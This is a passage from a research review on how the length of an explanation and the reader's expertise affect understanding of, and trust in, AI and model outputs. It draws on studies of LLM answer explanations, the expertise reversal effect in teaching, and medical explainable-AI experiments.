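The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment much too high. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual.

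People's reported confidence was a poor indicator of their behavior. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the simple visible model than in the complex hidden one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. This difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

### Longer answers and confidence

Extra detail made the model harder to predict in the apartment experiments, and in a chatbot's answer it can also make readers overconfident in that answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the main finding is about the readers.

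In one experiment with 179 people, researchers varied the length of the explanation and the certainty it expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Participants became more confident with each increase in length, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, where 0.5 is chance.

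Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of certainty regardless of the model's actual confidence, so only the reasons could have helped. For these readers, a hundred words of reasons contained almost no usable information about whether the answer was right. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people judged the answers better. Choosing among "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" takes less than two bits, yet this wording helped readers more than the extra text did.

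Most of the participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. An expert could have checked the reasons against what they knew, so they might have got more usable information from the extra words.

### The expertise reversal effect

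Research on teaching provides the best evidence that readers' knowledge can change which of two explanations works better. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviews studies in which guidance helped beginners but did not help, or even harmed, learners who knew more.

The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few new items at a time, but knowledge in long-term memory lets people combine several items into one. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Nine letters chosen at random take about 42 bits to encode, but three abbreviations from a familiar list of 1,000 take about 30. A reader who doesn't know the abbreviations cannot use the shorter code.

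A beginner lacks such knowledge, so detailed guidance takes its place. An expert who receives the same guidance has to compare it with what they already know, which takes up working memory without teaching them anything. The table gives some of the effects Kalyuga lists, as differences in test scores measured in standard deviations. A positive number means people learned more from the first format, and a negative number means they learned more from the second.

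| Formats compared | Beginners | More knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with text / diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Gas simulation with pictures and symbols / symbols alone | 1.60 | −1.39 |
| Worked examples / solving problems | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Definitions within the text / separate glossary | 1.08 | −0.79 |

The wiring-diagram result is close to a ranking reversal in description length. The text supplies information that beginners lack and experts don't need. Under an ideal code, the text would add little to the message length for experts, because they could predict most of it. But printed text has the same number of words for everyone, and Kalyuga argues that experts may be unable to avoid processing the redundant part.

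The glossary result is harder to express in bits. Both formats contain the same words and definitions, so they have about the same length for any given reader. Yet beginners learned more when each definition was next to the unfamiliar word, while university students learned more when the definitions were at the end. A description length that ignores the effort of finding information would not capture this difference, even if it used each reader's own prior.

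Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Beginners learned about 0.51 standard deviations more with high support than with low support, while more knowledgeable students learned about 0.43 standard deviations more with low support. The effect was weaker in languages and the humanities.

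Whether experts and laypeople need different explanations also depends on the test. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned about statistical analysis. The researchers made some of them "experts" by giving them an introduction with extra examples and illustrations. The reversal appeared when students applied what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. Expertise here means knowing a particular kind of task well. Kalyuga notes that even a preschool child can be an expert in this sense, for example at folding paper, so a professor may need a beginner's explanation of an unfamiliar network.

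### Experts who want more detail

Experts sometimes need more explanation, not less. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The doctors preferred explanations that weighted every attribute of the patient and sorted the attributes into evidence for and against the diagnosis.

They also cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which familiarity with a subject went with a preference for more detail. The study had 100 students compare models of different sizes. They found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was employment, which they were expected to know about, and smaller ones when it was contact lenses.

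These results are compatible with the expertise reversal effect if the extra material differed in kind. The experts already knew what the text on the wiring diagram explained. From the longer explanations, doctors could learn how much weight the system gave to facts about a patient, which they could not have known beforehand. Their medical knowledge probably also made each attribute quick to read. A description length based on the doctors' prior could reflect both their knowledge and what they lacked, since familiar background adds few bits and a missing attribute may require corrections. But the doctors and students only reported what they preferred or found comprehensible, so neither study is evidence that they could predict the longer models better.

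### The same AI explanation for both groups

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which laypeople and primary care physicians received explanations of a diagnosis, some written by language models. The laypeople showed more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically, and experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped the least experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experienced experts.

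A person's knowledge can vary from one question to the next, so *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) had participants rate whether they knew each answer immediately, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. People who could not solve a problem judged the AI's answer much more accurately with any of three kinds of explanation than with the answer alone. People who knew the answer could check the AI's answer without an explanation.

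Explanations can still help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of this variation is probably chance, but it would be risky to assume that one explanation suits every member of a profession. Explanations also improved laypeople's performance in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), where 4,302 crowd workers classified reports as normal or abnormal.

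Trust follows a different pattern from accuracy. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants used an AI to decide on loan applications, and their average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. Explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust was better calibrated. *Show Me How* (2025) gave novices and better-informed users the same explanations of what would have changed an AI's decision. The better-informed users found them easier to understand, but the two groups' trust did not differ significantly. Experts can also trust algorithms too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that professional forecasters were less willing than laypeople to use an algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

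Many studies ask only for people's impressions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased perceived understanding and trust among 128 participants, but neither rating measures whether people could predict the system. In Sun's study, an AI judged claims, and people rated explanations of its verdicts as more useful than no explanation only when they knew nothing about the claim. Familiarity with the claim did not affect how much they agreed with the AI.

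*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, reports trust and diagnostic performance separately. Explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies that measured decisions. Because these counts are separate, they do not show that the clinicians who gained trust also made better diagnoses.

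Most of these comparisons show that an explanation helps one group more than another, which is a weaker finding than a ranking reversal. If explanation A improves laypeople's accuracy by 20 percentage points and experts' by 2, A may still be the best choice for both. To find a reversal, researchers have to test at least two explanations on both groups, as the teaching experiments did with diagrams and glossaries.

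### How well length predicts what people do

These experiments counted words, lines, concepts or features, which gives an explanation the same length for every reader. None measured length under the reader's own prior. By these counts, length predicts reading time fairly well, though the number of new concepts matters more than the number of lines. In the apartment experiments, length also predicts how well people could simulate a model, and they did better with two visible weights than with eight. Length predicts preference poorly, and longer answers can raise trust without making it more accurate.

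The experiments that controlled length most carefully also did the most to remove differences in knowledge. Lage and colleagues invented aliens for this purpose, and Fürnkranz and colleagues chose topics their workers were not experts in. The teaching experiments compared people with different knowledge but did not count bits. The evidence that humans understand short explanations better therefore concerns speed and simulation for readers with little background knowledge. It remains an assumption that a particular number of bits measures understanding for both experts and laypeople.

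Researchers could test whether description length under the reader's prior matters by having linguists and laypeople guess each next word of several explanations. From the guesses, they could estimate the probability each reader assigns to the text, and so its length for that reader. Other members of the same groups could then use the explanations to predict what a network will do. If length under the reader's prior matters, linguists should do relatively better with "copula verbs" and laypeople with the list of eight words. If both groups do equally well with the list but the phrase is much shorter for linguists, the difference in bits would not have predicted understanding.
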